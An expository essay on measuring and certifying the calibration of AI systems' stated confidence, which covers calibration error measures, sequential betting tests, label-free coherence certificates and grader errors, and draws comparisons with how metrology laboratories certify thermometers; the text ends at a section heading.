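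Grouping figures into bands can make the measured error too low, because errors within a band can cancel. Kumar and colleagues proved that banding never makes the error look larger than it is, and they constructed an extreme case in which the banded error is 0 and the true error (a root mean square) is at least 0.49. They also tested a recalibrated image classifier on 25,000 pictures. Its error appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 bands, but finer bands showed that it was at least twice that. Using more bands reduces the cancellation but increases the bias from chance, so an ECE of 0.02 is hard to interpret without knowing how many bands and answers were used.

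This conflict disappears if the system can state only a few figures, since each band then holds a single figure. Kumar and colleagues proposed a method that limits the figures in this way. It fits a smooth correction to the system's raw figures, divides the corrected figures into bands with equal numbers of cases, and outputs the average for each band. Token probabilities rarely repeat, but language models that state their confidence in words or numbers often use few figures even without this method, as the small model that Alves and Vermeersch tested did.

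### Testable measures and useful ones

The choice of calibration measure matters when estimates rarely repeat. In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) call for a measure with both properties. A measure is testable if a finite sample can establish that its value is close to zero, and actionable if a value close to zero protects people who act on the estimates.

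ECE is actionable but not testable in general. Suppose a system states figures that are all near 0.8 but all different, such as 0.8137 and 0.7962, and 80% of its answers are right. If each answer really had about an 80% chance of being right, the ECE is close to 0. If the later decimals perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones in some complicated pattern, the ECE is about 0.32. Because each figure occurs only once, we can't use the sample to tell which case is true without assuming that answers with nearby figures are about equally likely to be right.

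Write p for the confidence stated for a random answer, and y for 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Rossellini and colleagues compare three measures:

- ECE = E|P(y = 1 | p) − p|
- Distance from calibration = the smallest possible E|g − p|, where g is any perfectly calibrated set of figures for the same answers
- Cutoff Calibration Error = the largest value of |E[(y − p) · 1{p in I}]| over all intervals I

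Here E is an average over answers, and 1{p in I} is 1 if p lies in the interval I and 0 otherwise. Distance from calibration, which other researchers proposed in 2023, is the smallest average change to the figures that would make them calibrated. The new measure, Cutoff Calibration Error, is based on answers whose confidence lies in some range, such as "at least 75%". It is the difference between the number of those answers that were right and the number that the figures implied, divided by the total number of answers, for the range where this value is largest.

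For the 1,000 answers, the range with the largest gap is the whole scale, where the figures implied 800 right answers and there were 740. The Cutoff Calibration Error is therefore 0.06, the same as the ECE. In the variant with 240 right answers at 70%, the totals match, but the 90% group is 30 right answers short and the 70% group is 30 over, so the Cutoff Calibration Error is only 0.03.

Two inequalities connect the measures:

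(distance from calibration)² / 9 ≤ Cutoff Calibration Error ≤ ECE.

A low ECE guarantees a low Cutoff Calibration Error, which guarantees a short distance from calibration. Neither guarantee works in reverse. For example, a system might get 75% of its answers right but state 74% confidence for every right answer and 76% for every wrong one. Changing each figure by one point, to 75%, would make it perfectly calibrated, so its distance from calibration is at most 0.01. But an overseer who accepts answers rated 75% or more would accept every wrong answer and reject every right one.

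Suppose accepting a wrong answer carries a loss of 0.75 and rejecting a right one a loss of 0.25, so the break-even point is a 75% chance of being right. The overseer loses 0.375 per answer on average, while someone who knew what the two figures really meant would lose nothing.

| Measure | Value in this example | Estimable from a finite sample? | Protection for the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.385 | Only if the system uses few figures | Reinterpreting the figures could not reduce the average loss by more than the ECE |
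| Distance from calibration | At most 0.01 | Yes | None |
| Cutoff Calibration Error | 0.195 | Yes | No order-preserving reinterpretation could reduce the average loss by more than twice this error |

The protection that Cutoff Calibration Error offers covers only reinterpretations that keep the estimates in the same order, such as treating 90% as 85% and 70% as 60%. Rossellini and colleagues defend this restriction on the grounds that nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. An overseer who accepts everything above a threshold fits this assumption.

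*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) studies the most that a decision-maker could gain by adjusting a system's stated probabilities before acting on them. Estimating this gain from a finite sample requires restricting which adjustments are allowed. Requiring adjustments to change gradually along the probability scale is not enough, but requiring them to preserve the order of the probabilities is.

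"Estimable" can still mean a very large sample. The margin that Rossellini and colleagues prove for Cutoff Calibration Error, with probability 1 − δ, is

(20 + √(2 ln(1/δ))) / √n.

At 1,000 answers and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.71, which is too loose to be useful because the measure cannot exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 200,000 answers. The bound is pessimistic because it covers every population and every interval at once. A verifier who knows the overseer's threshold in advance can measure calibration much more precisely. Among the 1,000 answers, for example, figures of at least 75% implied 540 right answers, but 510 were right. The discrepancy is 0.030, with an ordinary 95% margin of about 0.017.

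### Tests that stay valid as results accumulate

Ordinary significance tests assume that the verifier fixes the sample size beforehand. A company monitoring a deployed system will instead look at the results every week and may stop when something looks wrong. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking an ordinary test this way is certain to get a significant result eventually, even if nothing is wrong.

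Betting avoids this problem. Suppose an auditor suspects that answers given at 90% are right only 85% of the time. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and bets on each of these answers. A right answer multiplies the money by 0.85/0.90, or about 0.944, and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.15/0.10, or 1.5. If the 90% is accurate, the bet is fair, since 0.9 × 0.944 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1. A series of fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20, so an auditor who rejects calibration on reaching $20 has at most a 5% risk of a false alarm, however often they check the results. On the 600 answers at 90%, the auditor would finish with about $1,540. On 60 answers with the same share right, they would finish with about $2.

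The auditor has to choose each bet before seeing its outcome. They can base later bets on earlier results, but picking 85% after looking at all 600 answers would invalidate the test. Statisticians call the multiplier from each bet an e-value.

Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, developed e-values for forecasts that give a full probability distribution, such as one for tomorrow's wind speed, and applied them to 22 German weather stations. At Schwerin, the e-value, a running measure of the evidence against calibration, had grown more than ten-million-fold for the 24-hour wind forecasts by the end of 2011. By March 2014, when the data ended, it had fallen almost to zero. The forecasts were biased throughout, but the bias changed direction at the end of 2011, so the two errors nearly cancelled over the whole period. An ordinary test at the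 end would have missed them, whereas the sequential test could validly reject calibration in 2011. In simulations, the e-values detected miscalibration about as often as ordinary tests if the auditor could stop at any time, but less often if only the final value counted.

Late outcomes are a problem for these tests. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) considers forecasts made several periods ahead, where new forecasts come out before anyone can check the old ones. Multiplying the e-values is then not valid in general, and one correction severely reduces the test's ability to detect miscalibration. Tests of AI systems that give medical or legal advice would often have the same problem, since outcomes may take months to emerge.

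Sequential tests can also miss errors that auditors could detect only with more information. In *Bet on Features*, Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues (2026) audited Chronos-2, a forecasting model, on sales at 1,115 stores. The model forecast quantiles, so if it was well calibrated, sales would be at or below its 70% quantile on 70% of days. An auditor who knew only how often past sales had stayed below the forecast rarely detected miscalibration at the middle quantiles. Auditors who also knew which days had promotions, or which were Saturdays, detected it far more often.

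Their method does not assume that outcomes are independent or that conditions stay the same, but the auditor needs information about where the errors lie. Antonov and colleagues prove that without this information, the guarantee against false alarms still holds, but the auditor may have no systematic chance of finding the problem. In the pharmacist's case, an auditor who could not tell questions about drug interactions from questions about doses would find nothing wrong as long as the mix of questions stayed the same.

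### Certificates that need no correct answers

A verifier can sometimes prove miscalibration without knowing any of the right answers. Suppose a program reads customer messages and estimates, in separate queries, the probability that each message asks for a refund and the probability that it does not. If both estimates average 80% and the true share of messages that ask for a refund is q, the averages are off by |0.8 − q| and |0.8 − (1 − q)|. These errors add up to at least 0.6 for every q, so the average calibration error over the two questions is at least 0.3.

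*Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) extends this reasoning to larger sets of logically related questions to produce a certificate, a lower bound on the average calibration error across the set. Kato tested four programs on two public collections of texts, asking each program to choose a category for a text and to answer separate yes-or-no questions about the categories. One of the eight combinations of program and collection failed a preliminary test. The other seven produced positive certificates, ranging from 0.029 to 0.194, and each certificate first became positive after between 170 and 1,580 texts. The lowest was for Jev, a commercial model described in its documentation as calibrated. The certificates were between about half and nine-tenths of the calibration error estimated using the correct categories.

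The method assumes that the texts are independent draws from one source and that the verifier has the logical relations right, including, for a choice question, that the listed categories cover every possibility. A certificate does not show which question's estimate is wrong. In the refund example, the 80% for "asks for a refund" might be exactly right, with all the error in the other figure.

A certificate of zero means only that the method found no contradiction. A program that always gave 80% to "refund" and 20% to "no refund" would be coherent even if nobody ever asked for a refund. The amount of incoherence also doesn't measure the amount of miscalibration. Suppose half the messages ask for a refund, and a program always answers the first question correctly with 0% or 100% but always gives 50% to the second. Both sets of figures are calibrated, but they never add up to 100%. Kato's certificate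 for calibration accounts for this and is zero here, whereas a simple count of contradictions would flag every message.

### Passing the test without knowing anything

In 1998 Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about a subject can still become calibrated in the long run, whatever the outcomes are. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) describes the setting as a game in which, each round, the forecaster announces a probability and an opponent decides whether the event happens. The opponent has seen all earlier forecasts and outcomes but not the current forecast.

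The forecaster has to choose figures partly at random. Otherwise the opponent could predict the next figure, make the event happen whenever the figure was below 50%, and prevent it whenever the figure was 50% or more. Every figure would then be off by at least 50 percentage points.

One proof uses the minimax theorem from game theory. If the forecaster knew the opponent's strategy, including the odds of any random choices, it could announce the true probability each time and be calibrated. The theorem implies that some randomised forecasting rule can guarantee the same result, up to a small error, without that knowledge. The rule works against every opponent, including the weather and a stream of users' questions.

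Another kind of proof gives an explicit method. For each figure on a grid, the forecaster keeps a tally of the number of times the event followed that figure, minus the number expected from that figure. Suppose the tally is +3 for 60% and −1 for the next figure, 70%. The forecaster then says 60% with probability 1/4 and 70% with probability 3/4, which balances the tallies because 1/4 × 3 = 3/4 × 1. Whether or not the event happens, the sum of the squared tallies then rises by only a small amount on average. There is always either a figure with a tally of zero or a positive tally followed by a negative one, because the tally for 0% cannot be negative and the tally for 100% cannot be positive. The tallies therefore grow much more slowly than the number of forecasts, and the average error approaches zero.

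With the classical methods, the total error over T forecasts grows no faster than about T^(2/3), so the average error shrinks at least as fast as about 1/T^(1/3). Ignoring constants, the average error is at most 0.1 after 1,000 forecasts and 0.01 after a million. Zhang's algorithm slightly improves the rate.

*The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) showed that making the test more sophisticated does not solve the problem. If a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would pass a test of a finite series of forecasts and outcomes at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities were, then someone who knows nothing can also pass it at least 95% of the time with a suitable random strategy. The argument is again minimax. A forecaster who knew the opponent's strategy could pass at that rate by reporting the true probabilities, so some random strategy passes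 at that rate against every opponent.

These strategies require ongoing feedback on outcomes, so a fixed model tested once on new questions cannot use them. A service that constantly adjusts its confidence figures to recent results could, and its calibration record might then reflect those adjustments more than any ability to tell good answers from bad ones.

Proper scoring rules reward resolution as well as calibration, so the miscalibrated three-level system beat the constant 74% system by 0.0144 on the Brier score. Over 1,000 shared questions, the 95% margin on that difference is about 0.007, so the comparison would favour the three-level system. With 100 questions, the margin is about 0.023 and the result would be inconclusive. A forecaster that relies only on bookkeeping cannot tell which answers are more likely to be right, so a well-informed rival should score better on the same questions.

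Comparing a forecaster with its rivals is only a partial solution. The Brier score has no natural pass mark because it depends on how hard the questions are, and beating an uninformed rival proves little. A forecaster who sees its rivals' figures before stating its own can also score nearly as well as the best of them without knowing anything about the subject. Comparison with a baseline can mislead too. In *When a High Score Is an Illusion*, Ni, Medda and Okhrati (2026) examined a score based on how forecasts and outcomes rank relative to a baseline. Using the same reference observations to compute both rankings can inflate the score. In a Beijing air-quality archive, this reuse accounted for 91% to 95% of the expected scores of seven forecasts.

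### Who decides whether an open-ended answer is right

An answer key settles whether a multiple-choice answer is right. A legal memo or a treatment plan needs a grader, and collecting more answers does not average out a grader's systematic mistakes. If the true frequency of right answers is q, and the grader rejects a share a of the right answers and accepts a share b of the wrong ones, the measured frequency is

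q(1 − a) + (1 − q)b.

If 5% of right answers are marked wrong and 5% of wrong answers are marked right, a system that is right exactly 90% of the time at 90% confidence would appear to be right only 86% of the time, and so would look overconfident. Error rates of about 6% in both directions could explain the whole 5-point gap at 90% confidence in the 1,000-answer example, but only 2.5 points of the 10-point gap at 70%. They would have no effect at 50%.

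Grading errors can also hide overconfidence. Suppose the grader recognises every right answer but is taken in by 30% of the wrong answers given at 90% confidence. A true frequency of 85% would then measure 89.5%, and the system would look almost perfectly calibrated. This could happen if wrong answers given with high confidence are also unusually persuasive, or if the grader is another language model with the same misconceptions. A verifier can have experts regrade a random subset to estimate a and b, and then solve the formula for q:

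q = (measured frequency − b) / (1 − a − b).

The verifier should do this separately for each confidence level, since the grader's error rates may differ between levels. This makes results from a small sample even less precise.

The verifier also needs to decide whether a confidence figure applies to each claim or to the whole answer. If a memo makes ten claims, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, the memo has only about a 35% chance of being free of errors. A figure of 90% at the top could be well calibrated for single claims but far too high for the whole memo. Some requests, such as advice on how to word a difficult letter, may have no agreed right answer, in which case calibration in the usual sense cannot be measured.

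Expert grading is expensive, so samples tend to be small. Zhou and colleagues report that practitioners often build test sets of 10 to 50 cases. Even if 50 answers all carried the same confidence and 85% were right, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points.

### Which questions count

A calibration result also depends on how the verifier chose the questions. The small test sets that Zhou and colleagues describe are often adaptive, meaning that testers use the results so far to pick the next cases where they expect trouble. Zhou and colleagues' sequential method can use these cases to provide valid evidence that the system performs below a chosen standard on some sizeable group of cases, sometimes after only 20 observations. But they stress that cases chosen this way cannot be used to estimate average performance, and the same reasoning applies to calibration. Difficult cases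 will usually make a system look more overconfident than it is in ordinary use, as *Humanity's Last Exam* probably does.

To estimate calibration in ordinary use, a verifier needs a random sample of the questions people ask. Some questions can be more likely to be selected than others, as long as the verifier knows each question's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. If the mix of questions later changes, as in the example of drug doses and interactions, the verifier can reweight the results without grading new answers, provided accuracy within each group of questions has stayed the same. Weighting can't account for questions that had no chance of being sampled, such as those from a hospital that joined the service after the test.

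## How measurement science certifies an instrument

Laboratories that check thermometers, scales and pressure gauges have much the same problems as someone checking an AI system's confidence. They can take only a limited number of readings, their references are imperfect, and customers will use the instruments in conditions that differ from those of the test. Metrologists have agreed on ways to handle these problems and to report the results on a certificate.

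### Checking one thermometer

Suppose a customer sends a laboratory a digital thermometer that displays temperatures in steps of 0.1 °C. A technician puts it in a stirred water bath next to a reference thermometer whose errors the laboratory knows. After correcting for those errors, the technician finds the bath is at 20.00 °C. Nine readings from the customer's thermometer (six of 20.3, two of 20.4 and one of 20.2) average 20.3 °C, so its error at 20 °C is +0.3 °C.

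This error is an estimate, so the laboratory has to work out how far off it could be. *The expression of uncertainty and confidence in measurement* (2024), a guide from UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, introduces the possible causes with questions someone measuring a room's temperature might ask, such as "How well can I read it?" and "Am I warming it up?" The laboratory lists the relevant causes in an uncertainty budget and enters each as a standard uncertainty, which corresponds to one standard deviation.

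| Cause | What the laboratory knows | Standard uncertainty (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference thermometer | Its certificate gives ±0.04 °C, with a coverage factor of 2 | 0.04/2 = 0.020 |
| Uneven bath temperature | The two thermometers' temperatures differ by at most 0.05 °C | 0.05/√3 = 0.029 |
| Rounding of the display | The rounding error is at most 0.05 °C | 0.05/√3 = 0.029 |
| Scatter of the readings | Nine readings have a standard deviation of 0.06 °C | 0.06/√9 = 0.020 |

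NIST's *SOP 29* (2019), a procedure from the US national measurement institute, describes the conversion in the first row. The laboratory divides the uncertainty on the reference's certificate by the coverage factor. Dividing by √3 turns a pair of limits into a standard deviation, assuming all values between them are equally likely.

Errors from independent causes partly cancel, so the laboratory adds their squares:

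√(0.020² + 0.029² + 0.029² + 0.020²) = 0.05 °C.

It then multiplies the result by a coverage factor, k = 2, to get an expanded uncertainty of 0.1 °C. If the possible values follow a normal distribution, the thermometer's true error has about a 95% probability of lying between +0.2 and +0.4 °C. After similar tests at two other temperatures, the certificate might contain these results:

| Reference temperature (°C) | Thermometer reading (°C) | Error (°C) | Expanded uncertainty, k = 2 (°C) |
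|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.1 | +0.1 | 0.1 |
| 20.0 | 20.3 | +0.3 | 0.1 |
| 40.0 | 40.5 | +0.5 | 0.1 |

### A record of the error

The certificate records how wrong the thermometer is, and how precisely the laboratory knows this, so that the user can correct for the error. It is not evidence that the thermometer is accurate. When the display reads 20.3 °C, the user subtracts 0.3. When it reads 30.4 °C, the certificate has no matching result, but the errors at 20 and 40 °C suggest subtracting 0.4. UKAS recommends allowing for some extra uncertainty when interpolating in this way.

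The corrected reading is less certain than the certificate's figure, because the user's conditions add further errors. Suppose the thermometer may have drifted by up to 0.1 °C since the test, and the user takes one reading instead of nine. The standard uncertainty is then

√(0.05² + (0.1/√3)² + 0.029² + 0.06²) = 0.10 °C,

and the expanded uncertainty is 0.2 °C, twice the figure on the certificate.

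This kind of record is the most useful part of metrology for AI confidence. For the most confident group in the earlier example of 1,000 answers, a certificate-style entry would give the stated figure (90%), the observed frequency (85%), the error (+5 points) and the 95% margin (2.9 points). An overseer with this entry could treat 90% as roughly 85%. They could not make that correction from a badge reading "verified", and one reading "failed" would lead people to discard usable figures.

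Correction does not make every instrument useful. If a thermometer is stuck at 20.3 °C, a laboratory can measure its error at many temperatures, but a user still cannot learn the temperature from its reading. The AI system that gave 74% confidence to every answer had the same defect.

People also have to use the corrections. Brunner, Thomas and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards fully automated metrological traceability in process monitoring* that users of paper or PDF certificates often just file them as proof of compliance, because applying the data takes time and expertise.

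### The chain behind the certificate

The customer has to trust the reference thermometer, so it needs its own certificate. A national measurement institute may have compared it with a better thermometer, with an expanded uncertainty of, say, 0.004 °C. The institute checks its own thermometers against physical states that occur at known temperatures, such as the triple point of water (0.01 °C), where ice, liquid and vapour coexist. Traceability means having an unbroken, documented chain of such comparisons, with an uncertainty at every step. Each step's uncertainty goes into the next step's budget, as the reference thermometer's did above.

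Two documents give laboratories a common method and vocabulary. The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, or GUM, sets out the method for uncertainty budgets. It starts with a measurement model, y = f(x₁, …, x_N), which relates the result to everything that affects it. For independent inputs, the standard uncertainty of the result is approximately

u(y) = √(Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² u(xᵢ)²).

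The derivatives account for how strongly each input affects the result. In the thermometer example they are all 1 or −1, so the formula reduces to adding squares. The international vocabulary (VIM) defines the terms, including "measurand", the quantity that someone intends to measure. UKAS regards defining the measurand as the most important step. For a room, the measurand could be the temperature at one spot now or the average at bench height over a day, and each would need a different method and uncertainty budget.

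A third document, the standard ISO/IEC 17025, sets requirements for laboratories, including staff competence, valid procedures, record-keeping and traceability, and for the certificates they issue. UKAS's *Reporting calibration results* (2025) explains that a certificate needs the measurement uncertainty, a statement that the instrument meets a specification, or both. A certificate that reports an uncertainty should also explain how the laboratory evaluated it. A checklist from NIST (2012) requires the measured value, expanded uncertainty, coverage factor and coverage probability. The checklist follows a 2010 policy from the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), and the policy's current edition, ILAC (2020), still has a section on uncertainty statements in certificates.

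Customers can rarely judge whether a laboratory meets these requirements, so accreditation bodies such as UKAS send assessors to check. UKAS-accredited certificates don't need to list the reference equipment, although auditors sometimes ask for a list. UKAS argues that a list would not show whether the staff were well trained or the procedures valid, which its assessors do check. *Traceability* (Wright and Knake, 2013) says that accreditation bodies in ILAC's mutual recognition arrangement must all apply ILAC's policies on traceability and uncertainty. This helps laboratories' certificates gain acceptance abroad.

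Assessors also look at results. In a proficiency test, an organiser sends the same instrument to several laboratories and compares their findings with a reference value. A common score is

Eₙ = (laboratory's result − reference value) / √(U_lab² + U_ref²),

where each U is an expanded uncertainty. A score between −1 and 1 is satisfactory. If a laboratory reports an error of +0.30 ± 0.10 °C and the reference value is +0.18 ± 0.05 °C, its score is 1.07, so it narrowly fails. If it had reported the same error with an uncertainty of 0.20 °C, its score would have been 0.58. The test therefore penalises laboratories that claim more precision than they have. A laboratory can pass by claiming very little precision, but its certificates will then be less useful to customers.

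National institutes have no higher laboratory to check them, so they check each other. Several institutes measure the same object, or carefully matched objects, and usually combine their results into a reference value. They then publish how far each result was from that value.

### Pass or fail near a limit

Some customers only want to know whether an instrument meets its specification. Suppose the specification allows an error of up to 0.35 °C in either direction. The thermometer's measured error of +0.3 °C is within this limit, but its true error could be as high as 0.4 °C. The thermometer passes under a simple acceptance rule, which considers only the measured error. It does not pass under a stricter rule that requires the measured error plus the expanded uncertainty to be within the limit.

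Both rules are legitimate, but they put the risk on different people. With a standard uncertainty of 0.05 °C, there is about an 84% probability that the true error is within 0.35 °C, so simple acceptance leaves the user with about a 16% risk that the thermometer doesn't meet its specification. The stricter rule would keep that risk below about 2.5%, but more good thermometers would fail. ISO/IEC 17025 requires the certificate to describe the decision rule unless the specification already includes one, and UKAS also applies this to statements of failure.

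A pass mark for AI confidence would also need a decision rule. The 90% figures in the earlier example were five points too high, so if a buyer required stated confidence to be within six points of observed frequency, they would pass under simple acceptance. They would not pass under the stricter rule, because the margin of 2.9 points means the gap could be nearly eight points.

### When to test again

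Instruments change with age and use. NIST's *Good Measurement Practice for Assignment and Adjustment of Calibration Intervals* (2019) warns that a single test provides only a one-time reference. Periodic retesting shows how much the uncertainty has grown and limits unnoticed errors. UKAS suggests that the owner of an instrument with a long, regular history may be able to predict its drift and correct for it. Otherwise, the owner has to estimate the largest likely change and add it to the uncertainty budget.

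The customer usually decides when the next test is due. This makes sense because the laboratory does not know how roughly the customer will treat the instrument or how serious an error would be. A laboratory may print a due date on the certificate only if the customer has agreed to it. The label on the instrument also has a space for the date, which the customer fills in unless the customer or the law requires the laboratory to do so. The laboratory is responsible for not overstating what it tested. UKAS tells laboratories to write "Limited Calibration" on the label if the test did not adequately cover all major parts of the specification.

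### Certificates that software can read

Metrologists are replacing paper calibration certificates with digital ones that software can read. A digital calibration certificate is a structured file with labelled fields for the results, uncertainties, dates and instrument. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) expects these certificates to eliminate copying errors and make tampering harder (*Metrology in the Digital Age*, 2025).

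Brunner and colleagues built a demonstration system that uses digital certificates to correct readings from up to four temperature sensors. When a user drags a certificate into the program, the software checks that:

1. the file has the standard structure
2. nobody has altered it since the laboratory signed it
3. the signature belongs to the laboratory that issued it
4. the laboratory's accreditation is still valid
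5. the certificate belongs to a sensor that is connected
6. the last test is recent enough under the user's own rules
7. the tested temperature range covers the range the process needs.

Germany's accreditation body issues the electronic credentials that laboratories use to sign certificates, and revokes them if it suspends or withdraws a laboratory's accreditation. Software can therefore check whether a laboratory is currently accredited, which a printed logo cannot show.

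If the checks succeed, the program fits a curve to the recorded errors, corrects each reading as it arrives, and calculates the reading's uncertainty. This combines the uncertainty from the certificate with the uncertainties due to hysteresis (a difference in readings depending on whether the temperature was rising or falling) and imperfections in the fitted curve.

This can save money. In the demonstration, the process must stay between 0 and 2 °C. An operator who knew only the manufacturer's specification for a sensor, ±0.5 °C, could safely accept only readings from 0.5 to 1.5 °C. With corrected readings and an uncertainty of 0.1 °C, the operator could accept readings from 0.1 to 1.9 °C, and fewer goods would need retesting.

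If a reading goes outside the range that the laboratory tested, the program hides the corrected value until the reading returns to that range. If the certificate has expired, the user can still use it temporarily, but a red light shows that a check has failed.

Software that displays a test record beside an AI system's answer would similarly need to check the record's issuer, version, date and range. Checking the range would be much harder than for a thermometer, where it only requires comparing numbers.

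Digital certificates are still being developed, even for thermometers. The structure check cannot detect results that make no sense, and not all laboratories label their data the same way yet. The programme of the *6th International DCC-Conference* (2026) included a challenge to test whether different organisations' certificates for weights work together. *Editorial for Special Issue "Metrological Traceability"* (Hall, 2026) identifies a deeper difficulty, which is that metrologists learn much of their craft from colleagues and leave many assumptions unwritten, but software needs them written down.

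### Applying metrology to machine learning

In *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, argues that national institutes can help build confidence in AI because they are independent of the companies that develop it and already specialise in uncertainty and traceability. They could supply standard data sets, develop evaluation methods, and test AI systems throughout their lives. NPL also accepts that metrology's thoroughness makes it hard to keep up with AI, and that the continuing assessment of AI systems against requirements is probably a job for other organisations.

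NPL's researchers have tried to fit machine learning into the GUM. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson and colleagues, 2024) treats a trained program as the function f in the measurement model. A physicist normally derives f from an understanding of the instrument, but machine learning fits f to data, so f itself is uncertain. The researchers want uncertainty estimates to include the uncertainty in f and the noise in the inputs, and to grow when a new case is unlike the training data. Their framework is for programs that output a quantity, such as a temperature.

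A diagnosis or a legal answer is not a quantity. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, by Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025), addresses programs that choose from a list of categories. The GUM offers little help with such programs. The current VIM limits "measurement" to properties that have magnitude, and uses "examination" for determining those that don't, such as the colour of a paint sample. Some metrologists, including authors at NIST and New Zealand's measurement institute, would prefer a broader definition of measurement. When Bilson and colleagues wrote, the VIM's editors were still discussing a new chapter on properties without magnitude.

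Bilson and colleagues propose that a program should report a probability for every category, as the counterpart of the distribution that the GUM uses for a quantity. Reporting only the confidence, which is the probability of the most likely category, leaves out how the remaining probability is divided. Suppose a program gives the most likely of six diagnoses a probability of 50%. The other five might have 10% each, or one might have 46% and the rest 1% each. The confidence is 50% either way, but in the second case a doctor needs to distinguish between only two diagnoses. Entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.84 in the first case and 0.50 in the second.

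Later calculations also need the full set of probabilities. For example, a program might give a plot of land an 80% chance of being forest, which stores 100 units of carbon, and a 20% chance of being grassland, which stores 20. The expected carbon is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84 units, with a standard deviation of 32. If only 60% of such plots are actually forest, the expected carbon should be 68 units, so the program's poor calibration makes the estimate 16 units too high.

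One of the paper's case studies concerns land cover in a 20 km square in Scotland. A program classified each satellite pixel as forest, cropland, grassland or settlement from light measurements in ten bands. Its method explicitly modelled four of the five sources of uncertainty the researchers had identified, including imperfect knowledge of atmospheric haze. They trained the program on 10% of the available pixels from an image taken on 1 June 2020, then tested it on the other 90% and on an image from 1 June 2021.

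| Test image | Wrong classifications | Brier score (scaled) | Cross-entropy (scaled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 1.2% | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| June 2021 | 5.7% | 0.15 | 0.57 |

On both scaled scores, 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than always giving each category's overall share as its probability. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily. It rose about sevenfold while the error rate rose less than fivefold, which suggests that the program made many of the new mistakes with high confidence. Its probabilities became less certain in 2021, but apparently not by enough. Carefully modelling the known sources of uncertainty did not remove the need to check the probabilities on the new year's image.

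The test was also easier than it looks. The correct answers came from earlier land-cover maps made by another program, not from site visits. The researchers kept only pixels whose category had not changed over three years and which that program had classified with a probability above 95%, leaving 4.7% of the area. The error rates show how often the results differed from the earlier maps on the clearest pixels, so errors over the whole area would probably be higher.

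Metrologists have also worked on measuring calibration itself. In *Extending confidence calibration to generalised measures of variation*, Thompson and Desai (2026) extend the expected calibration error (ECE) to cover the full set of probabilities, checking whether a program's second choice, third choice and so on are each right as often as their probabilities imply. On simulated predictions with perfect calibration, the error given by the new measure approached zero as the sample grew from 10,000 to 10 million, but the error given by an earlier entropy-based measure did not. The simulations show that the new measure won't report a large error for a well-calibrated program if the sample is large enough, but not how well it detects poorly calibrated ones.

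### Where the comparison with instruments fails

The most obvious difference between an instrument's readings and an AI system's confidence is that the confidence has no physical reference. A thermometer is calibrated through a chain of comparisons that ends at something like the triple point of water, which is the same in every laboratory. An AI system's confidence in its diagnoses is checked against biopsies, follow-up records or the opinions of specialists, who sometimes disagree.

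Metrologists have a partial answer in ISO 33406, a 2024 standard for reference materials with non-numerical properties, which Bilson and colleagues describe. If a producer can determine such a property by measuring a quantity, such as a melting point, the usual traceability rules apply. If the producer instead compares the material with reference data or another reference material, the accompanying documents should name that reference. A verifier of AI confidence could similarly report where the correct answers came from. In the Scottish study, this would show that they ultimately came from another program's output. The verifier would still have to estimate separately how often the reference is wrong, for example by having experts regrade a sample.

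Some AI tasks have a much firmer reference, such as a proof that a computer can check. The other half of the comparison, the share of answers that were right, is also straightforward because it is an ordinary count with a margin of error that anyone can calculate. But checking calibration takes far more data than testing a thermometer, because a single right or wrong answer provides almost no information about calibration, while a technician can estimate a thermometer's error from one reading.

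AI calibration also depends heavily on the mix of questions, as in the pharmacist's case. Thermometers, too, respond to things other than temperature. If humidity might affect a digital thermometer, UKAS suggests holding the temperature constant and varying the humidity. The laboratory then includes any effect in its uncertainty budget or changes its method to remove it. A verifier can do much the same by taking answers with the same stated confidence and comparing their accuracy across topics, users or languages.

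This works best when the verifier knows what to vary. UKAS lists nine common environmental influences on measurements, including vibration and air pressure, and physics helps rule out most of them for a given instrument. Nobody has a comparable list for questions to a chatbot. Interpolation is also much harder to justify for an AI system. A thermometer's error at 30 °C probably lies between its errors at 20 and 40 °C, but there is no reason to expect an AI system's error on drug interactions to lie between its errors on doses and diagnoses. Adel and colleagues set out the requirement that uncertainty should grow for unfamiliar cases. This is a sensible response, but a program can meet the requirement only if it can recognise unfamiliar cases.

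The third difference is that AI systems can change suddenly, while most thermometers drift gradually enough for recalibration intervals to make sense. An AI developer can replace a model overnight, and the old test results then describe a system that customers no longer use. Repairs can also change an instrument's errors suddenly, and ISO/IEC 17025 requires certificates to include the results from before and after any adjustment or repair, if they are available. But a new version of a model can differ so much from the old one that it is more like a different thermometer than a repaired one. Keeping the same version doesn't fully solve the problem, since the Scottish program was unchanged between its two tests and still made nearly five times as many errors on the second.

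An NPL invention suggests a way to detect such changes sooner. Thermocouples, which are electrical temperature sensors, drift unpredictably at high temperatures. Adel and colleagues describe one that contains a small piece of metal with a known melting point. While the metal melts, the reading levels off, and the device can correct its error by comparing that reading with the known melting point. Similarly, an AI service could mix questions with known answers into its normal work and use them to recheck its confidence figures after every update. It would need hundreds of these questions at each confidence level and would have to keep them out of the model's training data.

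## How weather services verify their probabilities and tell the public

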